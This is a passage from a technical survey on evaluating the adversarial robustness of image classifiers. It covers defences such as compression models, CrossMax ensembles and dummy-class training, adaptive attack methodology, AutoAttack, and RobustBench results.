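| Compression model | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior and its realistic version, HiFiC | 1.0%, 11.8% | 0.0%, 6.7% | 0.0%, 1.8% |
| MRIC | 26.7%, 39.0% | 12.2%, 21.1% | 2.9%, 6.4% |
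| CRDR | 16.3%, 34.5% | 8.6%, 21.2% | 4.1%, 8.0% |

More realistic reconstructions were harder to attack in every case. The study attributes this to real robustness rather than gradient masking. This claim is better supported than most, because the models use no randomness and have usable gradients. The attacks included PGD through the compression model, BPDA with a network trained to imitate it, and gradients taken from versions with a different level of realism.

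But the attacks used only ten PGD steps by default, and MRIC faced no attack other than PGD. Its 39.0% accuracy at 4/255 is close to the 44.23% that *NADD* claims as a record at the same budget. It would be surprising if a compression model and an ordinary classifier came that close without any adversarial training. The fall in accuracy towards zero at larger budgets is only weak evidence that the attacks worked properly at 4/255.

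Other evidence weakens the case for a link between realism and robustness. DiffPure also produces realistic images, and its accuracy fell sharply under better attacks. Liu and Wei compared diffusion purifiers and found no consistent relationship between robustness and Fréchet Inception Distance, a common measure of how closely a set of generated images resembles real ones. The compression results therefore show that realism makes a short attack harder. Much of the remaining accuracy probably reflects an unfinished attack, and runs with hundreds of steps and several restarts would show how much.

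### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

Ensemble Everything Everywhere, a 2024 defence by Fort and Lakshminarayanan, also processes the image before classification, but without a generative model. It shrinks the image to several resolutions, adds noise, enlarges the copies to the original size and adds noise again. One network takes all the copies together as input, and small classifiers attached to several of its inner layers each score every class. The idea is that an attack that fools one layer may not fool the others.

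A rule called CrossMax combines the scores. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score across the layers from all of that class's scores. It then sorts the results for each class and keeps one near the middle, so that no single layer can decide the label. The table shows an invented example with three layers, where an attacker has fooled only the last one.

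| Layer | Original scores, dog and cat | After both subtractions |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5, 3 | 0, −2 |
| Second | 4, 3 | 0, −1 |
| Third | 0, 20 | −20, 0 |
| Combined | 3, 8.7 (average) | 0, −1 (middle value) |

A simple average would choose cat, but CrossMax chooses dog. Each final score depends on only a few of the layer scores, and a small change to the image can alter which ones. This makes CrossMax harder to test and probably explains why it masks gradients.

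The original paper claimed 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 at an L-infinity budget of 8/255, with over 90% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. The defence needed neither adversarial training nor repeated runs of the network. As visual evidence, the paper showed that unbounded attacks turned a blank image into something like the target class. Attacks often produce such recognisable images on robust networks, but usually produce what looks like noise on ordinary ones.

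In a plot of the loss around an image, the gradient masking that Zhang and colleagues found within the budget appeared as many sharp spikes. Fixing the random draws removed most of the spikes but left a dip where gradient descent could get stuck. Their transfer attack from a copy without CrossMax avoided both problems and cut accuracy to 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100. A second attack, which started at three times the final budget of 8/255 and gradually reduced it, cut accuracy to 14% and 16%.

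Some of the successful changes were still recognisable, such as dog-like features on a picture of a cat. So although readable gradients are common in robust networks, they do not show that a network is robust. ME-Net, an earlier defence that reconstructs images from a subset of their pixels, also produced readable changes but had little robustness under adaptive attack.

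## How should an evaluation be designed?

Many failed evaluations share a few mistakes, such as stopping the attack too early, using a loss that doesn't fit the defence, or attacking only part of the system. Carlini and colleagues turned the common mistakes into a checklist in 2019. They warn against following it blindly, because an ineffective defence could satisfy all the items, and some of the strongest defences, including the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, do not satisfy them all. The procedure below mostly follows the advice of Carlini and colleagues.

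### Make a claim that someone could refute

The designer first states the attacker's goal, knowledge and budget, and the accuracy the defence should keep. Without these, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false.

The claim should also not depend on too much secrecy. A defence may draw fresh noise for every image, but it may not rely on one secret list of numbers that it adds to every output. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker could work out that list by comparing the outputs with the expected ones.

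Random testing can't replace an attack. If a system fails in one in a billion random conditions, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, whereas an attacker searches for it deliberately.

The tester also needs to measure accuracy on clean images, because a defence that greatly reduces it may be useless. If the defence can reject images, the tester should report how many clean images it rejects at each rejection threshold.

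### Attack the whole system

The tester then runs an attack through every component of the defence. Carlini and colleagues suggest starting with EAD for L1 budgets, the Carlini-Wagner attack for L2 and PGD for L-infinity, then adapting the attack to the defence. If the designer used PGD for adversarial training, the tester also needs other attacks, because the network may have learned to resist only PGD.

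Tramèr and colleagues recommend keeping attacks as close as possible to plain gradient descent, because it is easier to find out why a simple attack failed. They also recommend a consistent loss, meaning that a higher loss always gives a stronger attack. The attack on asymmetrical adversarial training broke this rule by raising the score of a detector that did not affect the decision.

Removing parts of the defence is a useful check on the attack. If the network still looks robust without any of the components meant to protect it, the attack is faulty.

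Running many similar attacks adds little. According to Carlini, the original evaluation of Sabre included several nearly identical attacks but no adaptive or gradient-free one. It also reported 30% accuracy for adversarial training at a budget of 0.3, when the true figure was over 90%, which made Sabre look better by comparison.

### When the standard loss misses the decision rule

An attack can go through the whole network and still optimise the wrong objective, as dummy-class defences show. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, found that up to 40% of adversarial CIFAR-10 images fooled networks trained with several forms of adversarial training. They concluded that forcing a network to give clean and adversarial images the same label is too strict. Their defence, DUCAT, adds a dummy class for each real class, so a CIFAR-10 network has 20 outputs instead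 of 10. Training steers clean images mainly towards the real class and adversarial images mainly towards its dummy. If the network predicts a dummy class at test time, the defence returns the matching real class.

Suppose a photograph of a dog gets these logits during an attack:

| Dog | Dummy dog | Cat | Dummy cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

The standard objective compares the dog logit with the largest of the others. The difference is 3 − 5 = −2, so the attack appears to have succeeded. But the defence converts dummy dog back to dog and returns the correct label. With K real classes and dummy class y + K for true class y, an attack succeeds only if:

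max(z_y, z_y₊ₖ) − (largest logit among all other classes) < 0

Here the left side is 5 − 2 = 3, so the attacker still has some way to go.

*Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* pushes down both the true class and its dummy. The weight on the true class is:

α = 1 / (1 + exp(−c(z_y − z_y₊ₖ)))

The dummy gets the remaining weight, 1 − α. With c = 2, close to the best value in the study's tests, the example gives α = 0.018. The attack therefore puts almost all the weight on the dummy dog, and shifts weight back to the dog if the dog logit catches up.

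The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity budget of 8/255 for DUCAT combined with three forms of adversarial training.

| Training method | AutoAttack, 4,900 steps | DAWA, 100 steps | DAWA with several targets, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 58.6% | 32.0% | 29.5% |
| MART | 50.2% | 40.7% | 39.8% |
| Consistency | 57.2% | 34.0% | 31.3% |

A chart in the same study gives slightly different figures for the first row, 35.6% and 26.4%, but both pairs are far below 58.6%. The 29.5% result is also well below the 44% that the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues scored under AutoAttack. The dummy classes may therefore have made the network less robust, although the two networks differ.

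Before choosing a loss, the tester should write down exactly how the system converts the network's outputs into a final answer, because an attacker who knows this rule can include it in the loss. This counts against Wang and colleagues' argument that keeping the conversion step outside the network further weakens real attackers.

### Check that the attack has converged

An attack has not converged if more steps would make it succeed on more images. The simplest check is to double the number of steps and see whether the success rate rises. Carlini and colleagues expect white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet with a budget of 8/255 and a step size of 1/255 to converge in 100 to 1,000 steps, though they cite a case that needed a million. They see few realistic situations in which an attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

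An attack's success rate may level off only because the search is stuck. Restarting from about ten random points within the perturbation budget and trying different step sizes both help.

### Two ways to increase the strength

The tester should vary the budget and the confidence separately, because they reveal different problems.

In the budget sweep, the tester raises the budget ε until accuracy reaches zero. A minimum-distance attack gives the whole curve of accuracy against ε in one run. If it finds adversarial images at L-infinity distances of 2, 3, 5, 9 and 14 (out of 255) for five photographs, accuracy is 60% at a budget of 4, 40% at 8 and zero at 16. PGD needs a separate run for each budget, or a search for the smallest budget that fools the classifier on each image.

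Accuracy should never rise as the perturbation budget grows, since the attacker can still use every smaller change. If accuracy levels off above zero even at enormous budgets, the attack is faulty, and its result at the claimed budget is doubtful too.

The confidence sweep keeps the budget fixed and raises κ. For each κ, PGD solves:

maximise min( maxᵢ≠ᵧ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ᵧ , κ ) such that x′ is within distance ε of x

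A lead larger than κ does not improve the attack's objective, and projection keeps every image within the perturbation budget. This avoids a problem in many earlier high-confidence tests, where raising κ also increased the change to the image.

The tester needs to try several values of κ because the highest isn't always the most effective. A high κ helps against defences that disturb the image, but it made adversarial images easier to detect with Roth and colleagues' test. The sweep can stop once raising κ no longer changes the images. For instance, if the budget allows the wrong class's logit a lead of only 3, κ = 5 and κ = 20 give the same search.

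### Combine the results image by image

A real attacker can choose the best attack for each image, so the tester should count an image as broken if any attack breaks it. Suppose two attacks each break 60 of 100 images and together break 80:

| Result | Images |
|---|---|
| Both attacks succeed | 40 |
| Only attack A succeeds | 20 |
| Only attack B succeeds | 20 |
| Neither succeeds | 20 |

Robust accuracy against the two attacks combined is 20%. Reporting only the stronger attack would give 40%. With a different overlap, the same two success rates could give anything from 0% to 40%, so the separate averages don't determine the correct figure. Carlini and colleagues note that the strongest single attack often comes very close to the combined result, but a tester can't know whether it does without combining the attacks.

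For a defence that uses randomness, the tester should also check each successful image on fresh draws.

The result also depends on which images the tester picks. If the model correctly classifies a share p of n randomly chosen images under attack, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of p.

| Images tested | Margin of error at 20% accuracy | Margin of error at 50% accuracy |
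|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±7.8 points | ±9.8 points |
| 1,000 | ±2.5 points | ±3.1 points |
| 10,000 | ±0.8 points | ±1.0 point |

With 100 images, a measured accuracy of 50% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 40% to 60%. A sample of this size is enough to identify a defence whose accuracy falls to zero, but not to rank two defences a few points apart. Even if the attack succeeds on all 100 images, the true accuracy could be almost 3%.

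These margins of error account only for the choice of images. Even a precise result from testing 10,000 images with a weak attack doesn't show how well the defence resists stronger attacks.

### Attacks that avoid the defence's gradients

Gradient-free and transfer attacks help the tester check whether the main attack is working. The tester should again compare results image by image. If a gradient-free attack succeeds on images where PGD fails, Carlini and colleagues advise looking for what those images have in common. They also suggest trying a few hundred thousand random changes on about 100 images.

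The recommended source model for a transfer attack is one as similar to the defended model as possible, such as the same network without the defence. The tester should look for images that the source model misclassifies with high confidence, because they transfer better. An adversarially trained network is another good source, and images that fool several source models at once work even better.

Randomised defences often defeat gradient-free attacks even when the defences aren't robust, so the tester should also attack a version with the noise held constant. If the attack fails on that version, the attack needs repair. Once it works, the tester can gradually restore the randomness and measure how much accuracy returns.

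Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues argue in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) that designers should avoid randomness where they can. They fixed the noise in three published defences and compared each with its original version under PGD. The two versions of randomised smoothing were about equally robust when they classified an image by a vote over five or more noisy copies. A defence that moves images towards ones that are more likely under an energy-based model was almost equally robust with fixed and fresh noise.

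The result for DiffPure is less clear. It kept 88% accuracy with fresh noise, 67% with one fixed noise pattern and 83% when it alternated between two. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of its robustness comes from the denoising. But later attacks with exact gradients reduced its accuracy at 8/255 to far below 88%, so the attack Lucas and colleagues used was probably too weak to measure DiffPure's robustness with either fresh or fixed noise.

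The tester should publish the code, the trained network and every attack setting. Carlini and colleagues also ask for a single command that runs the complete defence on one image, so that others can check they are attacking the right system.

### Warning lights for a failing attack

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned several familiar warning signs into automatic checks.

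| Indicator | What triggers it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the program can't compute it | BPDA or a loss based on logits |
| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points within an L2 distance of 0.001 | Average the gradient over random draws or nearby points |
| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial image but returned a later, harmless one | Keep the best image found |
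| Incomplete optimisation | At least 1% of the total improvement in the loss came in the last ten steps | Take more or larger steps |
| Transfer failure | The image fools a stand-in model but not the defence | Include the missing components |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | Change the loss |

For example, if the attacker's loss falls from 4 to 0 over 100 steps, and 0.2 of that fall comes in the last ten, those ten steps account for 5% of the fall and the attack should continue.

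The tester checks the gradients and the stability of the loss on about ten images before running the full attack. Silent success, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure can be detected only after the full attack has run. If the attack fails and none of these problems appears, the tester runs it again without a limit on the perturbation size.

Pintor and colleagues found previously unnoticed silent success in the PGD code of the four most popular Python attack libraries. The choice of implementation therefore matters as well as the choice of attack. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) presents AttackBench, which ranks existing implementations of gradient-based attacks under the same conditions.

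Pintor and colleagues applied the indicators to seven defences, using 100 images for each. They already knew that six of the original evaluations were wrong, and they included the seventh defence, Deep Neural Rejection, to show that the indicators also work on detectors. Every original evaluation triggered at least one indicator.

| Defence | Accuracy under the original attack | Accuracy after repairs |
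|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 67% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 0% |
| Ensemble Diversity | 48% | 0% |
| One detector from Turning a Weakness into a Strength | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression with an altered output layer | 74% | 1% |
| Deep Neural Rejection, a detector | 75% | 3% |

PGD triggered no indicators on an ordinary network, which had 0% accuracy under attack, or on an adversarially trained one, which had 48%. The repaired attack on k-Winners-Take-All still triggered two indicators, correctly, because Tramèr and colleagues had reduced accuracy to almost zero by averaging over ten times as many nearby points.

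The indicators are harder to interpret for six other published models, which kept 47% to 90% accuracy. Attacks with no limit on perturbation size failed on at least two of ten images for each model, and Pintor and colleagues call all six evaluations unreliable. An attack that fails without a limit is certainly flawed, but it may still work well at 8/255, so we can't infer from this result how much too high the accuracies are. A defence that triggers no warnings isn't necessarily robust either, because the indicators cover only known kinds of failure.

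### Planting an adversarial image

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues test an attack by giving it a problem with a known solution (*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, 2022). Their binarisation test changes the network so that an adversarial image certainly exists near every test image.

The tester creates many slightly altered copies of one image, some well inside the budget and others exactly at its edge. The tester runs all the copies through the network up to its second-to-last layer, then trains a new last layer to give the inner copies one label and the edge copies another. If the new layer separates the two groups perfectly, every edge copy is an adversarial image for the original. If it can't, the tester skips that image.

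The original attack then runs on the altered network, and its score is the share of images for which it finds an adversarial image. Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 95%. For comparison, they also test about as many random points as the attack has steps. An attack score of 97% means much more if random guessing scores 5% than if it scores 90%.

This comparison matters because the tester can adjust the difficulty, and a careless tester could make the test so easy that almost any attack would pass. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack passes.

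Detectors need two versions of the test. The attack has to find a planted image that the detector accepts in the ordinary version, and one that the detector rejects in the inverted version. An attack that ignores the detector might pass one of these by luck but is unlikely to pass both.

The original attacks on 11 of 13 published defences failed the test, and two of those defences had not yet been broken. For a defence by Sarkar and colleagues, the attack found planted images only 4% of the time because a programming error let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed the error and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack scored 100%, and the defence's accuracy fell from a reported 60.15% to at most 1%. For a detector by Yang and colleagues, the attack scored 26% on the ordinary test and 63% on the inverted one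 because it did not account for the detector. An adaptive attack scored 99% and reduced accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

The test missed two bad evaluations. In one, the attack steered images away from the label the network predicted instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The test could not reveal this error because the altered network makes no mistakes on the original images. In the other, random guessing already succeeded more than 75% of the time.

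Four of the improved attacks also failed the test, although they had broken the defences they targeted. A failed test therefore shows that an attack may be missing some adversarial images, but those it finds still count as evidence against the defence.

### A plan for rounding and noise

A hypothetical CIFAR-10 defence rounds every pixel value to 5 bits, adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and classifies the result with a network trained on noisy images. It repeats this 20 times and returns the most common label. Its designers claim at least 60% robust accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The attacker knows everything except the noise draws, may choose any wrong label and submits each image once.

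The tester picks 1,000 test images at random before running any attack. Because the defence may classify the same image differently from run to run, the tester puts each finished adversarial image through the whole defence 100 times and counts the attack on that image as successful if more than half of the classifications are wrong. If several attacks produce candidates for the same image, the tester picks the best candidate using one set of runs and confirms it with a new set.

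The attack's loss should match the defence's majority vote over noisy copies of the image. Suppose a wrong class leads by 40 logits in five of the 20 copies, and the true class leads by 2 in the other 15. The wrong class leads by 8.5 on average, so an attack on the average margin appears to succeed, but it loses the vote 15 to 5. If the loss caps the wrong class's lead in each copy at κ = 5, the wrong class trails by 0.25 on average, and the attack has to improve on the copies it is losing. With κ = 0, the attack would stop at the decision boundary, where fresh noise could easily restore the true label. The plan therefore includes several values of κ between 0 and no cap.

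| Test | Settings | When to stop | Expected result if the attack works |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD without rounding or noise | Margin loss, 100 steps of 1/255 | Doubling the steps breaks no more images | Accuracy close to 0% |
| PGD with rounding only | The same, with BPDA treating the rounding as having a slope of 1 | The same | Accuracy close to 0% |
| PGD with rounding and fixed noise | The same 20 noise draws at every step and in the final vote | The same | Accuracy no higher than with fresh noise |
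| PGD on the full defence | 200 steps, 20 fresh draws per step, ten restarts, κ of 0, 2, 5, 10 and 20 | Doubling the steps or draws breaks fewer than five more images | This is the main measurement |
| PGD with a smoothed loss | The same, but averaging over 16 nearby points as well | The same | Little further reduction |
| Transfer | PGD within the budget at κ = 50, on an undefended and an adversarially trained network | Doubling the steps breaks no more images | Breaks almost no image that direct PGD misses |
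| SPSA | 100 images, one fixed noise draw, 8,192 directions per step | 100 steps, or sooner if the label changes | Breaks almost no image that PGD misses in the same setting |
| Random search | 100 images, one fixed noise draw, 10,000 random points each | All points tried | The same |
| Budget sweep | PGD on the full defence at 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 255 | Accuracy reaches zero | Accuracy never rises |

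Rounding to 5 bits should barely hinder an attacker with this budget, who can push practically every value to another level. SPSA needs larger shifts, because rounding hides very small ones. Shifting each value by 4/255 in both directions covers almost the whole 8.2/255 gap between levels, so most values will change level.

The indicators should show a zero gradient before the tester adds BPDA and an unstable loss before the tester averages over the noise. The binarisation test works best with the noise fixed, because fresh noise would make it hard to separate the inner and edge copies perfectly. With fixed noise, the test checks the loss and the treatment of rounding, but not the averaging.

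The claim is refuted if fewer than 570 of the 1,000 images survive all the attacks at 8/255. If the true accuracy were 60%, so few would survive by chance less than 3% of the time. Adversarial images at 10/255 would not refute the claim, nor would an error on the tenth submission of the same image. If the attacks without noise fail, the tester has learned nothing about the claim and has to repair those attacks first. If 640 images survive and every check succeeds, the tester can report that robust accuracy is at most about 64%, give or take three points depending on which images were chosen.

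### The cost of adaptive evaluation

One objection is that this is a lot of work with no natural end. With 1,000 images, 200 steps, 20 draws, ten restarts and five values of κ, the main attack alone needs 200 million gradient computations, which would take about 11 hours at an assumed 5,000 per second. DiffPure takes 4.13 seconds per ImageNet image, so running it that many times on one processor would take 26 years, even without computing gradients. Tramèr and colleagues add that adaptive attacks can't be automated, so every new defence also takes an expert's time. A better attack may still appear the following year, however much the tester does.

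Evaluators can avoid some of this computation. The indicators need only about ten images to find a useless gradient, and a defence that a simple attack breaks needs no further testing. A better understanding of the defence can also save a great deal of computation. DAWA overtook AutoAttack's final result after three steps because its loss fitted the defence. Tramèr and colleagues found that their successful attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the designers had tried, and that the necessary techniques already existed.

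Publishing a defence's code saves time for researchers who re-test it. When Athalye and colleagues tested the ICLR 2018 defences, they spent five times longer rebuilding them than attacking them, according to Carlini and colleagues. In 2019, only one paper re-tested existing defences for every ten that proposed new ones.

A mathematical proof of robustness would remove the need to search for better attacks, and Carlini and colleagues recommend one wherever possible. But proofs usually require a network designed for them, and they cover only the images checked. In 2019, the best defences without proofs also appeared far more robust than the best defences with them.

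Zimmermann and colleagues reply to the objection by comparing a robustness claim with a mathematical theorem. A reader can reject a faulty proof without proving the theorem false, and critics likewise shouldn't have to break a defence to show that its evaluation is inadequate. On this view, the designers are responsible for evaluating the defence adequately, because they want others to believe the claim.

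The slower a defence is, the weaker the attacks it is likely to face, and the better its score will look. Even with 100 images and no restarts, the DiffPure test would take about three months on one processor, so most testers will use fewer steps or draws. Designers can reduce this problem by providing a faster version for testing, and testers can help by reporting how accuracy changed as they added steps and draws. If accuracy was still falling when the computing time ran out, readers should treat the last figure as provisional.

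## How much robustness survives standard attacks, and can the attacking be automated?

A fixed set of attacks that needs no tuning takes far less work to run than an adaptive evaluation and makes results comparable. The usual choice since 2020 has been AutoAttack, by Croce and Hein.

### The four parts of AutoAttack

AutoAttack runs four attacks one after another, and each works only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break.

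| Part | Kind of attack | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | PGD that adjusts its own step size | 100 steps, any wrong label |
| APGD with a loss called DLR | The same search with a different loss | 100 steps for each of nine target classes |
| FAB | Minimum-distance attack that uses gradients | 100 steps for each of nine target classes |
| Square Attack | Random search that uses only the output scores | 5,000 queries |

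The nine targets are the wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. On CIFAR-10, that covers every wrong class.

Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with steps of twice the budget, or 16/255 at the usual setting. Steps that large can cross the whole permitted range but are too coarse to settle on a value between its ends. The attack checks its progress after 22 steps and then at shorter and shorter intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best image found so far.

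Adjusting the step size helps the attack a little. With cross-entropy loss, the best-performing version of fixed-step PGD left an average accuracy of 54.8% across 43 models trained for L-infinity budgets, and APGD left 54.0%. Changing APGD's loss to DLR lowered the average to 48.5%, so the choice of loss mattered much more than the step size.

### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

A margin loss avoids the problem of a saturated softmax, but its size still depends on the scale of the logits. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) removes that dependence by dividing the margin by another difference between logits:

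DLR = −( z_y − maxᵢ≠ᵧ zᵢ ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

Here z_y is the logit of the true class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. For the cat photograph with logits of 4, 2 and 1, the loss is −2/3, or about −0.67. Multiplying the logits by 100 gives −200/300, so the loss doesn't change. The attacker tries to raise the loss, which is positive only when the classifier's label is wrong. If the logits change to 3 for cat, 3.5 for dog and 1 for fox, the loss is 0.5/2.5, or 0.2.

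Because of the denominator, the loss can rise without the image getting any closer to a wrong label. Lowering the fox logit from 1 to −1, for example, raises the loss from −0.67 to −0.40, although cat still leads dog by 2. The loss is therefore not fully consistent in the sense Tramèr and colleagues recommend. Croce and Hein wanted the loss to favour images where the two leading classes are close together and well above the third. In their tests, the ordinary margin loss was up to 21 percentage points worse than DLR on a single model and never more than 5 points better, so this side effect seems to do little harm.

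The targeted version compares the true class with the chosen target and replaces z₍₃₎ with the average of the third and fourth logits. Without that change, the fraction would always equal 1 when the true class ranked first and the target third, and the attack would have no gradient to follow.

### What the re-test found

Eight of the 49 deterministic models that Croce and Hein re-tested lost more than 30 percentage points of robust accuracy. The only model that didn't fall scored 0.03 points above its published figure, which its designers had measured using PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

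The table gives the accuracy of five CIFAR-10 networks, in percent, at an L-infinity budget of about 8/255.

| Training method or defence | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| Control of neural level sets | 81.3 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 | 43.2 |
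| Adversarial interpolation | 90.3 | 71.4 | 37.5 | 39.0 | 66.9 | 36.5 | 68.7 |
| Jacobian regularisation | 93.8 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 58.1 | 71.4 | 0.3 | 15.5 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |

The three gradient-based attacks give results within half a point of each other on the first network, but at least one of them fails badly on each of the others. The cross-entropy attack hardly works against the second network because the network's logits are so large that the gradient vanishes. Dividing the logits by a constant fixed the attack. Against k-Winners-Take-All, FAB did not fool the network on any image, while Square Attack, which uses random search, did better than any of the gradient-based attacks.

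APGD with DLR was the most reliable part, never more than 12 points behind the best single attack on any of the 49 models. Cross-entropy was up to 89 points behind.

One MNIST network also has a proven lower bound on its robust accuracy, because its designers trained it to make such a proof possible. The bound is 93.32% at a budget of 0.3. AutoAttack left 93.96%, so its result can be at most 0.64 points too high.

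For randomised defences, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients per step and left out FAB, because randomness easily undoes its minimum-distance changes. Accuracy was lower than published in all nine tests and more than ten points lower in seven. The accuracy of one energy-based classifier fell from 47.6% to 9.9%.

Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, not the ultimate attack. For example, it left a k-Winners-Take-All network with 18.5% accuracy, while Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy of such networks to near zero.

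### Which defences RobustBench admits

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public leaderboard that ranks defended classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. The L-infinity budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The RobustBench team runs the attack itself instead of relying on the defence designers' results. If anyone finds a stronger attack on a listed model, the leaderboard shows the lower accuracy in a separate column.

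The leaderboard excludes three kinds of classifier:

- Classifiers whose gradients are zero, such as those that round their input. They need a gradient-free attack or BPDA, which is hard to standardise.
- Classifiers that use randomness. Averaging gradients with EOT isn't always enough, and the label can change from run to run, so even the definition of robust accuracy is different.
- Classifiers that run an optimisation loop for each image, because computing gradients through the loop is very difficult or expensive.

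Most of the rounding, noise and purification defences covered so far fall into at least one of these groups. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that randomness can improve robustness and that excluding it may bias the leaderboard. They prefer a reliable ranking of fewer defences, and say they will lift the restrictions once the excluded kinds have a reliable standard test. The results for diffusion purifiers support their caution, since DiffPure scored over 70% under AutoAttack before attacks with better gradients lowered its score.

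Satisfying the restrictions doesn't guarantee an accurate score. An early version of RobustBench listed k-Winners-Take-All at 18.5%, months after the attack by Tramèr and colleagues. Dummy-class networks such as DUCAT also appear to meet all three restrictions, yet AutoAttack overestimates their accuracy by up to 29 points. AutoAttack now flags results that may be unreliable, and the organisers ask for adaptive attacks on those models.

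### The best scores

In late 2020, the best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench had 65.87% robust accuracy at 8/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined all 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard, the newest from 2024. The most robust CIFAR-10 model correctly classifies 93.6% of clean images and 75.28% of attacked ones. The most robust ImageNet model correctly classifies 78.80% of clean images and 62.12% of images attacked at 4/255.

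Robustness has improved substantially since Mądry and colleagues' network scored 44.04%, but an attacker can still make the best CIFAR-10 model mislabel about a quarter of all images with changes that are hard to see. Both leading models use MeanSparse, a method that makes a network's features sparser after training. k-Winners-Take-All also makes features sparse, so testing MeanSparse with an adaptive attack would be more reassuring than using AutoAttack alone.

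*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists results for four adversarially trained ImageNet networks that bear on how much a tester would miss by running only PGD. All four networks were tested on the same 1,000 images, with a perturbation budget of 4/255.

| Network | No attack | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
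| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% | 4.3 points |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% | 2.5 points |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% | 1.6 points |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% | 1.6 points |

AutoAttack is stronger than plain PGD on every network, but the networks rank in the same order under both. On the CIFAR-10 network with very large logits, the attack on cross-entropy and the attack on DLR differed by more than 38 points. Plain PGD therefore comes close to AutoAttack when a network's gradients are sound, but a tester who runs only PGD can't be sure the gradients are sound.

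Even a high score covers only small changes to ordinary photographs. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust networks confidently disagreed, and asked people to choose between the two labels. Each network matched a person's choice 49% to 51% of the time on the pictures made with that network, no better than chance. The majority of the other participants matched that person's choice about 86% of the time.

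### Why adversarial training has held up

Adversarial training differs from most of the defences that failed because its goal is the quantity a tester wants to measure. The designer chooses the network's weights θ to solve:

minimise over θ: average over images of the largest L(θ, x′, y) within the budget

Adversarial training is designed to reduce what Uesato and colleagues call the true adversarial risk, the error on the worst image an attacker could choose, whereas rounding, noise and purification may only make that image harder to find. Adversarial training still produces an ordinary network with usable gradients, so attackers have been able to test it thoroughly with standard methods. Since the original adversarially trained network appeared in 2017, better attacks have lowered its accuracy by only a few points.

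But PGD only approximates the largest loss, and training against a weaker attack can leave a network unprepared for stronger ones, as with thermometer encoding. Adversarial training therefore doesn't guarantee robustness. In Croce and Hein's re-test, bilateral adversarial training fell from a published 58.6% to 29.4%, and a method based on feature scattering fell from 60.6% to 36.6%. Both were less robust than the older network of Mądry and colleagues. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) also cites evidence that TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, masks gradients at some settings.

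### What it costs on ordinary images

Papers on adversarial training usually report a network's clean accuracy but not what it would have scored with ordinary training. Bunzel collected the missing figures from published results. The table gives the average losses in clean accuracy, in percentage points. The comparison with the same architecture includes only the 90 models with an exact match. CIFAR-100 has small photographs like those in CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes.

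| Dataset and budget | Average clean accuracy | Loss against the same architecture | Loss against the best ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 of 0.5 | 91.8% | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity of 8/255 | 87.5% | 7.9 | 12.0 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity of 4/255 | 73.1% | 8.5 | 17.9 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity of 8/255 | 66.6% | 14.0 | 29.5 |

The last column overstates the accuracy lost to adversarial training, because the best ordinary network may be much larger or better designed. The comparison with the same architecture is fairer, but it may understate the loss because its baselines come from older papers and public code, while about a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 used additional training data.

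The leading robust model on CIFAR-10 mislabels 6.4% of clean (unattacked) images. That is only slightly worse than the undefended network that RobustBench listed in 2020, which mislabels 5.2%. But the best ordinary network mislabels 0.5%, so the robust model is wrong about 13 times as often.

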